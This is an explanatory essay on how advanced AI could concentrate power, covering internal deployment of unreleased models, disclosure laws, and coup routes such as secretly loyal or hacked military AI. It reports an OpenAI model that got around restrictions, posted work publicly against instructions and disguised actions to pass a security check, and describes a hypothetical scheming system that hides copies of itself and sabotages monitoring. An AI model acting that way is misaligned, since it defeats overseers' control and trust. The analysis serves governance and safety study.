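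Forethought expects the loops to start in that order because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can gather data on it from their own staff. Each new loop would add to the ones already running, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. The table uses effective compute, or computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute | Who would hold power |
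|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months | About 50% | 10^12-fold | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | About 75% | 10^18-fold | The same owners, plus chip suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All three | Years | About 90% | 10^23-fold | Also mining, construction and energy companies, with larger roles for China and the Gulf states |

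The percentages are rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. According to Forethought, the software explosion's 10^12-fold gain would equal about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 if past trends hold. The last figure in that column counts only energy available on Earth.

Power would be most concentrated in a software explosion, which Forethought also considers the least likely of the three to accelerate. A full-stack explosion is much more likely to accelerate eventually, but no single company owns the mines, power stations and factories that it needs. A leader that had to wait for them would depend on suppliers in many countries, any of which could refuse or ask for a share.

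This is less reassuring if a software explosion comes first and makes the others faster. Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip design cannot speed up by themselves, and progress accelerates only as industry expands. In the bumpy one, a software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and a slower hardware expansion follows. In the rapid one, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to cut the delays in making chips before the software gains run out.

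A single company would do best in the rapid scenario. In the bumpy one, a rival three months behind would reach the same plateau while the leader was still waiting for factories.

Power could also come from economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author labels speculative, considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world stood still, it would produce over 90% of world output after five years. The essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this, though five years would give them time to consider it. Growth on that scale would also require physical expansion that a laboratory can't manage alone.

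### Could a company overpower nations?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company might become more powerful than any government, even if no AI system is misaligned. She starts from the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch software flaws because other AI systems can discover so many of them. She expects a similar need for AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and drones, until every country's military depends wholly on AI.

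This is well supported for software security and mostly a forecast for the rest. A defender also may not need AI as strong as the attacker's. A bank can require customers to confirm large transfers in person, and an army can keep some weapons off its networks. Precautions like these slow an organisation down, though, and it may drop them if its competitors do.

Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, which fits Epoch AI's record. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead around "AI research parity" will quickly develop AI far stronger than its competitors'. Parity is the point when losing the company's AI systems would slow its research more than losing its human staff. The arithmetic supports her claim if takeoff is fast, as she specifies, and if rivals can't buy or steal the same speed-up.

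Cotra then supposes that the gap might be so large that neither human institutions nor any other AI could defend against the leader's systems. People would have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". This is the weakest part of the argument, because a large gap may not be decisive. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, close to the 30-month gap in the example. A company that had GPT-5 while everybody else had GPT-4 would have made a lot of money, but it could not have defeated an army. Cotra's conclusion holds only if the gap is much larger than that or includes a crucial ability, such as designing weapons that existing defences can't stop. Accelerating progress makes both more likely, but nobody knows how large a gap would be enough.

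She describes two ways the company could then gain power over a state. In one, the police and the military come to rely on the company's AI, which obeys the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command. She compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. The state would first have to buy the systems and put them in charge of important work. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change life outside them, partly because governments need time to develop expertise. During that time, officials could inspect the systems and rivals could catch up. But if the state put the systems into service without discovering whom they obeyed, the company would no longer need to be ahead.

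In the other scenario, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses "a vast army of superintelligent labor" to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra calls this plausible if takeoff is fast enough. Cyberweapons would fit the argument best, because they are software. Physical weapons need materials, workshops and tests, and people disagree about how much AI could speed up that work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come. They differ on what robots can do and on how much of industry depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down.

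A company planning to build weapons could hire workers and buy equipment, so it wouldn't need AI that could survive without people. But suppliers and staff would notice a weapons programme, and the government could send in the police or cut off the electricity before the weapons were finished. The company would therefore have to hide its work or finish it very quickly.

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, with the executive branch controlling model releases and the details of what the models are trained to value. This would stop a company from overpowering its own state, but it would also give a few officials the exclusive access that the company's leaders had before. It is therefore a better objection to Cotra's view of who would seize power than to the danger she describes.

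Cotra doubts that keeping several companies level is the answer, because it would be hard to engineer precisely and a tighter race leaves less time for alignment work. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. In the example with the three-month lead, this would keep the gap at three months instead of 30, because the rival would speed up on the same day as the leader. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. Under either rule, an outsider would have to check which models the company was running and what it had trained them to do.

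## Powerful models used only inside the company

Outsiders usually learn about a company's best model when the company starts selling it, and by then its staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) collected these examples in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They expect companies to keep more of their best models for internal use only, perhaps for as long as those models are in service. This internal use is the third premise of the argument, and it matters most once the models can do AI research.

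### What internal deployment involves

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They limit their report to the most advanced general systems, though the definition would also include a small program that sorts a company's email. They describe how the internal version of such a system might differ from the public one, who can use it, and what for.

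Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which do whatever the user asks. A company has less reason to test a model thoroughly if only its staff will use it, because there are no customers to disappoint. The company may not discover what the model can do, good or bad, until an employee happens to notice.

An internal model may also have far more permissions than a public one. To do AI research, it needs computing power, training data, the company's code, and the ability to run what it writes. Without deliberate limits, it might be able to change the software that monitors it or the code that trains its successor. In 2025 the best practice was for a human engineer to review AI-written code before it went into use, but AI may come to write code much faster than engineers can read it.

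Privileged access is the ability to use a model before anyone outside the company can. A company might give it to all its employees, a few teams, only its leaders, or, in the narrowest case, only the chief executive. Restricting access makes leaks and theft less likely, so a company could end up with very few users for security reasons alone. But fewer people would then know what the model can do or what the company's leaders are doing with it.

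Privileged application refers to what those users do with the model. They might ask it occasional questions, give it part of a project, or let it replace whole teams. Stix and colleagues worry most about using the model for AI research, because that produces a stronger model for the same users.

Someone with enough access could also change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request, to make it put their interests first. In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 reportedly had an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm it. People found that instruction in a public product, and they would have been much less likely to find it in a model with ten users.

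### Why competition might favour withholding models

Competition currently pushes companies to release models quickly, because customers can switch to whoever has the best one. Stix and colleagues think competition could start to discourage releases instead. A release gives rivals a useful tool and shows them how far ahead the company is. A company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to win nearly the whole market might therefore prefer to keep its model secret and put all its effort into the next one.

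Internal use might also be worth more than subscription revenue, because a company that went from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could make much faster progress. The company Safe Superintelligence already says that superintelligence will be its only product, which implies that it will keep every weaker model to itself.

Most companies can't keep all their models internal, because they need sales to pay for chips. They are more likely to withhold only their strongest model and keep selling the others, but that would still give people inside the company exclusive access to the best system.

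### Why outsiders might not notice a speed-up

Outside observers can watch AI companies buy chips and build data centres, and they can test the models that companies release. But a software intelligence explosion needs no extra hardware. If a company moved its chips from answering customers' questions to running automated researchers, its data centres would look much the same from outside. Stix and colleagues conclude that outsiders might see no warning of such an explosion until the systems were very advanced.

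The paper illustrates the possible speed with an example in which algorithmic efficiency first improves threefold a year. A new AI system then "triples the rate of progress", which here means ninefold a year. The company now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months.

This is a mistake, because going from threefold to ninefold a year only doubles the rate. If efficiency starts at 1 and improves threefold a year, then after t years it is

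E = 3^t

Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, so a threefold yearly improvement becomes ninefold (3² = 9). Tripling the pace fits three years into one, so the improvement becomes 27-fold (3³ = 27). At the tripled pace, a threefold improvement takes a third of a year, or four months, because 27^(1/3) = 3.

| | Improvement per year | Pace compared with before | Time for a threefold improvement |
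|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 3-fold | 1 | 12 months |
| The report's calculation | 9-fold | 2 | 6 months |
| A pace that really triples | 27-fold | 3 | 4 months |

Correcting the figure strengthens the example slightly, but the example also makes a bigger simplification by assuming that the new pace stays constant. Stix and colleagues also describe each improved system replacing the last and speeding up the research further. If r, the returns to software research, stayed above 1, each threefold improvement would take less time than the one before.

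Outsiders could see part of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic because Anthropic kept releasing models and other people kept testing them. If Anthropic had stopped releasing models, outsiders would have had little evidence except the company's own statements.

Outsiders might still detect a software explosion inside a company. Customers could notice slower service as the company moved chips to research, a long gap between releases would make rivals suspicious, and staff might leak information. A government could infer from these clues that something was happening, but not whether the hidden models were one year ahead of the public ones or ten.

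### Loss of control and hidden power

Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios that could result from this secrecy. In the loss-of-control scenario, the company's researchers unknowingly use a scheming AI system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The company asks the system to improve AI research. At first it does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and the company gives it more computing power and freedom. Then an ethics review delays an experiment, or a manager wants to change the system's objective. The system finds that quietly avoiding a rule lets it finish the task, and because training rewards finished tasks, it reinforces this behavior. Over many rounds, gaining resources and avoiding oversight become goals in themselves. The system might then leave hidden copies of itself on company computers, interfere with monitoring, or sabotage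 the safety research that could expose it.

Internal deployment makes this easier because the system has wide permissions and few people watch it. The company also wants to replace each system with a better one as soon as possible, so its staff may not have time to finish testing the current one. The scenario depends heavily on its most speculative step, in which training turns a useful shortcut into a lasting drive for power. By 2025, researchers had seen models scheme in controlled tests, though incompetently.

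In the power scenario, the danger comes from the people giving orders to an obedient AI system. A chief executive and a few trusted researchers keep unrestricted access to the company's next model to themselves, perhaps only because they fear leaks. They use it for company business, and later for their own ends. In an ordinary company, an executive who wanted to manipulate politicians would need help from employees, who might refuse or keep the emails as evidence. An AI system could find people's weaknesses, write the messages and plan the campaign without involving those employees. This could end in a coup. A government might also come to depend on the company's AI for advice and military planning until the company held power that voters never gave it, even if nobody intended this at the start.

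The report describes this growth of power as both undetected and unconstrained. It argues that a company with an enormous AI workforce could outcompete human businesses in almost any industry, that regulators would be too slow to respond, and that AI workers wouldn't strike. But a company couldn't take over industry after industry undetected, because its competitors would notice. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for abilities that stay on a computer, such as hacking or planning, than for economic dominance, which requires customers.

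### Losing the people who could object

A company can remove most of the people who might stop a power grab even if no one is planning one. Skilled AI researchers are extremely expensive, and once AI systems do the work better than they do, involving them slows it down. A company that keeps them involved may then fall behind one that doesn't. Even if it keeps its researchers on staff, it may gradually move them away from the most important work.

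At a large AI company, dozens or hundreds of people may see some part of a major release, and several may check even a small change. A leader who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into a model would have to deceive or persuade them. If AI systems wrote and checked the code instead, the leader might not have to do either.

Boards, regulators and journalists would also learn less about a company with fewer employees, because much of what they know comes from people who work there or used to. If AI also keeps the logs and drafts the incident reports, they will have fewer records written by a person. A small group is easier to bribe or threaten than a large staff. Outsiders, including a government, could also seize the company more easily, since a largely automated laboratory would keep running after its employees walked out. Whatever the leader's motives, there would be fewer colleagues to talk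 them out of a bad idea.

Automation might at first lead a company to hire more researchers, because AI tools can make each one more productive, until the AI can do the research without them. A company could also use some of its AI workers to audit its decisions and report wrongdoing, but they wouldn't be independent if the chief executive could change their instructions. In October 2026 this was still mostly a concern about the future, since Anthropic's staff reported that its AI did little research on its own.

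### Internal use in 2026

Much of the public evidence about unreleased models in 2026 comes from OpenAI's announcements of what its models had achieved. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. In May, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions from a model still in development to problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade.

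OpenAI publicized its unreleased models, at least when they did something impressive. Outsiders could check the models' proofs, but couldn't tell from a proof what else a model could do or how staff were using it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described problems with the model behind the Erdős result. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. It once posted its work publicly, although OpenAI had told it to share the results only on an internal channel. Another time, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past a security check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this kind of behaviour.

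OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI published this account several weeks after staff had started using the model again, so the public learned about the problem after the company had decided that it was safe to resume.

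The episode resembles the early part of the loss-of-control scenario, in which a system breaks rules to finish a task. But the model was still working on its user's task. A scheming system would have tried to hide that it was evading the security check, whereas this model openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

Its public post also leaked some of OpenAI's research. The model had found a better way to train a small language model, for a public contest to do so in the fewest steps. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. One of them was Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which credited the source.

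The public learned of another internal model because of an attack. That summer, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

In August, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI said it had added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from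 internal use, along with monitoring of everything the model does.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model was less reliable at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its models to be safe internally too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it shipped to users, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, and that this work could help shape future versions of GPT-6.

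All of this is good evidence that OpenAI has models nobody else can use and largely decides for itself when to talk about them. It is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI is trying to seize power, since unfinished products, trade secrets and safety problems are enough to explain the company's behaviour. Evidence of a power grab might include an executive with access that the board didn't know about, deleted usage logs, or a model trained to favour one person. None of the 2026 disclosures contains anything like that, but this is only mildly reassuring, because somebody planning a power grab would use the same secrecy to hide it. Withholding a model also leaves its developer with exclusive access, whatever the reason for withholding it.

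### Which laws reach internal use

Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They also read more than 20 American and European laws and bills to see whether any could apply. Many of these define "deploy" as "use", which could include a developer's own use. Three US Senate bills mentioned internal use explicitly, but none had passed. Colorado's AI Act, which had passed, covers systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, so a model that writes training code would mostly fall outside it.

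Other industries have stricter rules. An American company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. It must then stay within the quantity and number of exposed people it declared.

The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. It applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it "for own use", and Stix and colleagues argue that this covers internal deployment. But the Act uses that phrase for AI systems, while for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it refers only to placing them on the market. It also exempts research, testing and development before that point, so a company could argue that a model it uses only for AI research is exempt. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* mentions a later memo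 on the Act that discusses possible exceptions and objections.

Once a powerful model is on the European market, its provider must assess large-scale risks from its development as well as its use. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each such model by the time it goes on sale. A company that never sells a model may never have to write that report.

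California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

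New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and borrows much of California's approach, with a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A safety framework, and a report on each high-risk general-purpose model by the time it goes on the market | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A framework that covers internal use | The public |
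| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Its safety protocols | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state |

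California's rules suit the loss-of-control scenario much better than the power scenario. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. That definition probably wouldn't cover a chief executive using an obedient model to gain influence over ministers. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to tell anyone which of its leaders can use its strongest model, what they use it for, or how fast its unreleased models are improving.

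Stix and colleagues recommended that each company go further by setting rules on who may use an internal model and for what, creating a board to oversee internal deployments, and giving selected government agencies details of a model before staff start using it. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check some of this.

SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. A company that gave those jobs to AI systems would have fewer employees with that protection.

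## How a small group could seize power with AI, and who is best placed to

A chief executive who wanted to tamper with a model today would need help from colleagues, some of whom might refuse. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs help from far more people, including soldiers and officials, who can also refuse. The fourth premise of the argument is that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

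### Why coups need so many people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson distinguishes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to occupy important buildings, intimidate anyone likely to resist, and announce over the radio that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check him. This can take years, and it may be hard to say exactly when the coup happened. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and an authoritarian state by 2020.

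Military coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. Davidson explains this with *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, and they want to end up with the winners, so each of them does what he expects the others to do. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded.

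Suppose a general controls a tenth of the army. He takes the radio station and the defence ministry overnight, and in the morning he announces that the senior commanders support him. Most colonels may prefer the old government, but a colonel who speaks up alone risks arrest, and he can't safely ask the others what they think. So he goes along with the coup, which makes the announcement look true to the next colonel. Singh also describes a simpler method, which is to call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and see whether anybody objects.

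The same logic protects established democracies. American officers strongly expect each other to obey the Constitution, so a plotter would struggle to persuade any of them that the rest had changed sides.

Those who seize power need even more people to keep it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders became so widely unpopular that they handed power back to a more democratic government. Even dictators who have ruled for years have this problem. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, lists the censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats that every dictator needs, and observes that the most capable of them are also the most dangerous to him. A general who can win wars is well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to appoint loyal mediocrities, who have run their states badly.

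### What changes if AI does the work

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always depended on soldiers and police to use force, on officials to run the state, and on taxpayers to fund both. Because these people had to be willing to cooperate, they had some bargaining power. A state with autonomous weapons, automated offices and tax revenue from data centres might not need to bargain with them. Ball's team at OpenAI studies how free societies could adapt to very capable AI, though he was writing only for himself.

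An order to fire on demonstrators now passes from a president through several ranks of officers to soldiers, and it fails if enough of them refuse. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, lists possible mutiny against unlawful orders among the checks that military AI could remove. If armed robots obeyed the president, no one else would have to agree to the order. A protest strike would also achieve less if AI kept the trains and power stations running.

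Gunitsky and his co-author Bruce Schneier describe two ways AI could help an autocrat with unreliable subordinates. It could replace them, or it could monitor them without relying on informants who have their own interests, for example by flagging a change in a local official's spending or meetings. Gunitsky's title suggests that he doubts this will go smoothly. He opens with a Stanisław Lem story about a king who has himself mechanically extended through his entire capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but whose dreams begin to plot against him when he falls asleep.

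The danger could arise before an army is fully automated. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of the military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The loyal 10% would create the impression that the coup had succeeded, and no one would contradict it.

### What the AI would have to be able to do

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, including weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. The AI must also be able to control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers.

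The authors estimate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain in its use of computation, one project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work day and night, about five times a person's working hours, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. Each would also get through a month's or even a year's worth of human thought in a day. For physical work, the authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They acknowledge that robots would first have to improve significantly.

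According to the paper, all this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. Automated AI research matters here mainly because of timing. If it sped up progress sharply, abilities in weapons design, strategy and hacking might all appear at around the same time, before anyone had made rules for any of them.

### Loyalty to one leader

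An AI workforce has singular loyalty when somebody has openly built it to obey one leader or a small group. The authors don't expect this to happen by default, because courts, journalists and officials would probably insist that government AI follow the law. But it could come about through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable.

A company might replace its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers might want the system to refuse unethical instructions too, and managers might object that this would slow the work down. If the managers prevail, the system would follow unethical instructions that are legal, which could include giving the next model a hidden loyalty.

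An army that fears war might buy robots in a hurry, and their designers might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. A popular president might also deploy AI systems throughout the civil service and order them to put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials could resign in protest, but the courts could still let him go ahead.

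In each case, the leader could want obedient systems for ordinary reasons and think of a coup only later. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots to follow the commander-in-chief might be completely legal under current American law.

It's also hard to say what a robot soldier should do instead. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. Without those operators, the robot must either obey every order or judge for itself which orders are legal. A robot that could stop a coup would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted his order was lawful. Many people would be uneasy about giving a machine that authority, especially in a constitutional crisis where the president and the supreme court each claimed the law was on their side.

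### Access for a few

A small group could have exclusive access to the most advanced AI because one project is far ahead of the rest, or because only a few people within a project can use its best systems. Forethought expects rising costs, accelerating progress and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading projects. A project with a large lead might then extend it by lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, or even sabotaging them.

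Inside a project, restrictions meant to prevent leaks or misuse would tend to exempt the people at the top. The chief executive could demand unmonitored access, perhaps arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. A head of state could demand the same access by citing national security. Senior figures could also give their own projects more computing power to get more out of the same model than anyone else.

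Exclusive access to AI can help someone secure its loyalty, and loyal AI can help protect that access. A head of state with the best AI advisers could ask them how to get obedient robots into the army, and then whether those robots were loyal enough to support a coup. A chief executive whose AI engineers obeyed him could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, so that it appeared to serve its users while advancing his interests. Those systems could then protect his exclusive access by helping him fully while giving everyone else slightly worse work and misleading advice.

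### Coups with military AI

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The simplest is to exploit a flawed command structure. If the army's robots obey one person even when the orders are illegal, that person can order them to surround parliament. The plotter would need no technical skill and no lead in AI, but the army must already have deployed the robots.

Military systems secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command would let that person do the same. The army would test the systems it bought, but the supplier might have much stronger AI than the testers, and might even be the only organisation able to test them competently. The secret loyalty could also come from a company's internal models, if those models were already disloyal when they designed the weapons.

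A plotter could also hack the army's systems. Hackers can already break into military networks, but they don't gain an army by doing so, because few weapons can operate without people. If autonomous weapons were widespread, an attacker could disable some and take control of others. This would require a great many break-ins at once, but it might be feasible if one project's AI had designed most of the weapons in a hurry, because they might then share a lot of software and the same flaws. In Forethought's example, a president has reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for himself and a few senior officials. When the legislature opposes him, he uses those abilities to take over the army's robots and impose martial law.

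The fourth way is to build a new force quickly and in secret. It is the only one that works if the state has no military AI. Forethought expects that one project's AI could do more thinking about weapons in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then build the weapons without human workers who might reveal the plan.

Its example is less secretive than that description. A company automates AI research, replaces its own staff, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones only when the government tries to break up the monopoly. The drones then neutralise key military and government officials. Everyone would have seen the factories, and only the speed with which they could switch from civilian products to weapons would have been secret.

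### Coups without robot soldiers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Forethought argues that AI could make conventional coups more likely even if every soldier remains human. Mass unemployment and disputes over AI could cause the turmoil that often precedes coups. Governments might also become like those of oil-rich states, which tend to be less accountable because they are funded by oil instead of their citizens' taxes.

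In an executive coup, a head of state would use AI mainly for politics and administration. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI workers could audit every opponent's taxes, investigate every small breach of electoral law and read every public post. In Forethought's scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best political strategists for himself. His party wins landslide victories, and his opponents spend their time in court. He secretly carries out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can resist.

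The military coup scenario is a modern version of seizing the radio station. In it, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has almost succeeded. If Singh is right about how soldiers decide which side to back, the plotters have then done the hardest part without moving any troops.

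These routes to power differ in how much they depend on automated AI research and on earlier decisions by the armed forces.

| Path | Must the state already use military AI? | Does it need automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Yes | No, although faster research would add to the pressure to deploy robots |
| Secretly loyal military systems | Yes | In practice, probably yes, because with human developers the loyalty would be much harder to hide |
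| Hacking military systems | Yes | Probably, to get far enough ahead in hacking, unless a government kept the best models to itself |
| Rapid, secret build-up | No | Yes, along with automated factories |
| Executive coup | No | No, although an exclusive lead would help |
| Conventional military coup | No robots, but officers who rely on AI advice would make it easier | No, although an exclusive lead would help |

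A head of state could use any of these routes except perhaps a conventional military coup, which generals usually carry out. A company leader acting alone would need secret loyalties, hacking or a build-up of force, the three routes that depend most on automated research.

### Project Prometheus

Forethought combines several of these elements in a fictional scenario called Project Prometheus. The table shows what has to be true at each step.

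| What happens | What the step assumes |
|---|---|
| In 2030, the US government merges all leading AI development into one project and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. | The government centralises AI, so Reeves has no domestic rival and few people to answer to. |
| The project builds AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | AI can automate AI research, and nobody prevents Reeves from making the new workforce singularly loyal. |
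| Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which only he can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. | Reeves has exclusive access, and nothing in the adviser's training makes it refuse. |
| The AI workforce hides the loyalty in every new system, and each generation passes it to the next. Outside testers find nothing. | A hidden loyalty survives repeated retraining, and the project is too far ahead for anyone else to inspect its work properly. |
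| The US military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves. | The military automates widely and relies on a single source of AI. |
| The president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. | The robots obey Reeves over their commanders, and no remaining human force stops them. |

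Reeves begins with a lawful appointment and a fairly sympathetic worry about weapons, without setting out to seize power. Each step gives him the means for the next. He never has to outcompete anyone, because the government removes his rivals at the start.

The fifth step looks the least certain. Armies are cautious buyers, and Reeves would have only part of what he needs if the army bought its drones and communication networks from separate suppliers. The president could also have dismissed him at any time before the robots were in service. The last step is more plausible than it looks, because Reeves doesn't rely only on surrounding one building, which wouldn't defeat an army by itself. He also controls the networks the remaining human officers would use to find out whether anyone was resisting.

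### What might stop a coup

A government has police, courts and soldiers, and it can cut off a company's electricity. Governments are also much larger than companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, while the largest national economy produces about a quarter. So if a company starts to look dangerous, its government should be able to stop it.

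That depends on the government noticing in time, and under the disclosure rules of 2026 it would learn little about who controls a company's strongest model. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House that September hardly changes this. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Governments also act slowly. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will still work against vast AI workforces operating much faster.

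A government might also depend too heavily on a company to act against it. Mukunda's *Trillionaires and republics will be a toxic mix* gives the example of SpaceX, which launches American military satellites that its only competitor can't. In 2022, SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, declined to extend Starlink internet coverage over Crimea, which stalled a planned Ukrainian strike on the Russian fleet. Shareholders couldn't easily restrain him either. Musk has about 85% of the votes in SpaceX, and only the class of shares he controls can remove him, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism*. This kind of power is still limited, since Musk could withhold a service from the Ukrainian army but couldn't give it orders.

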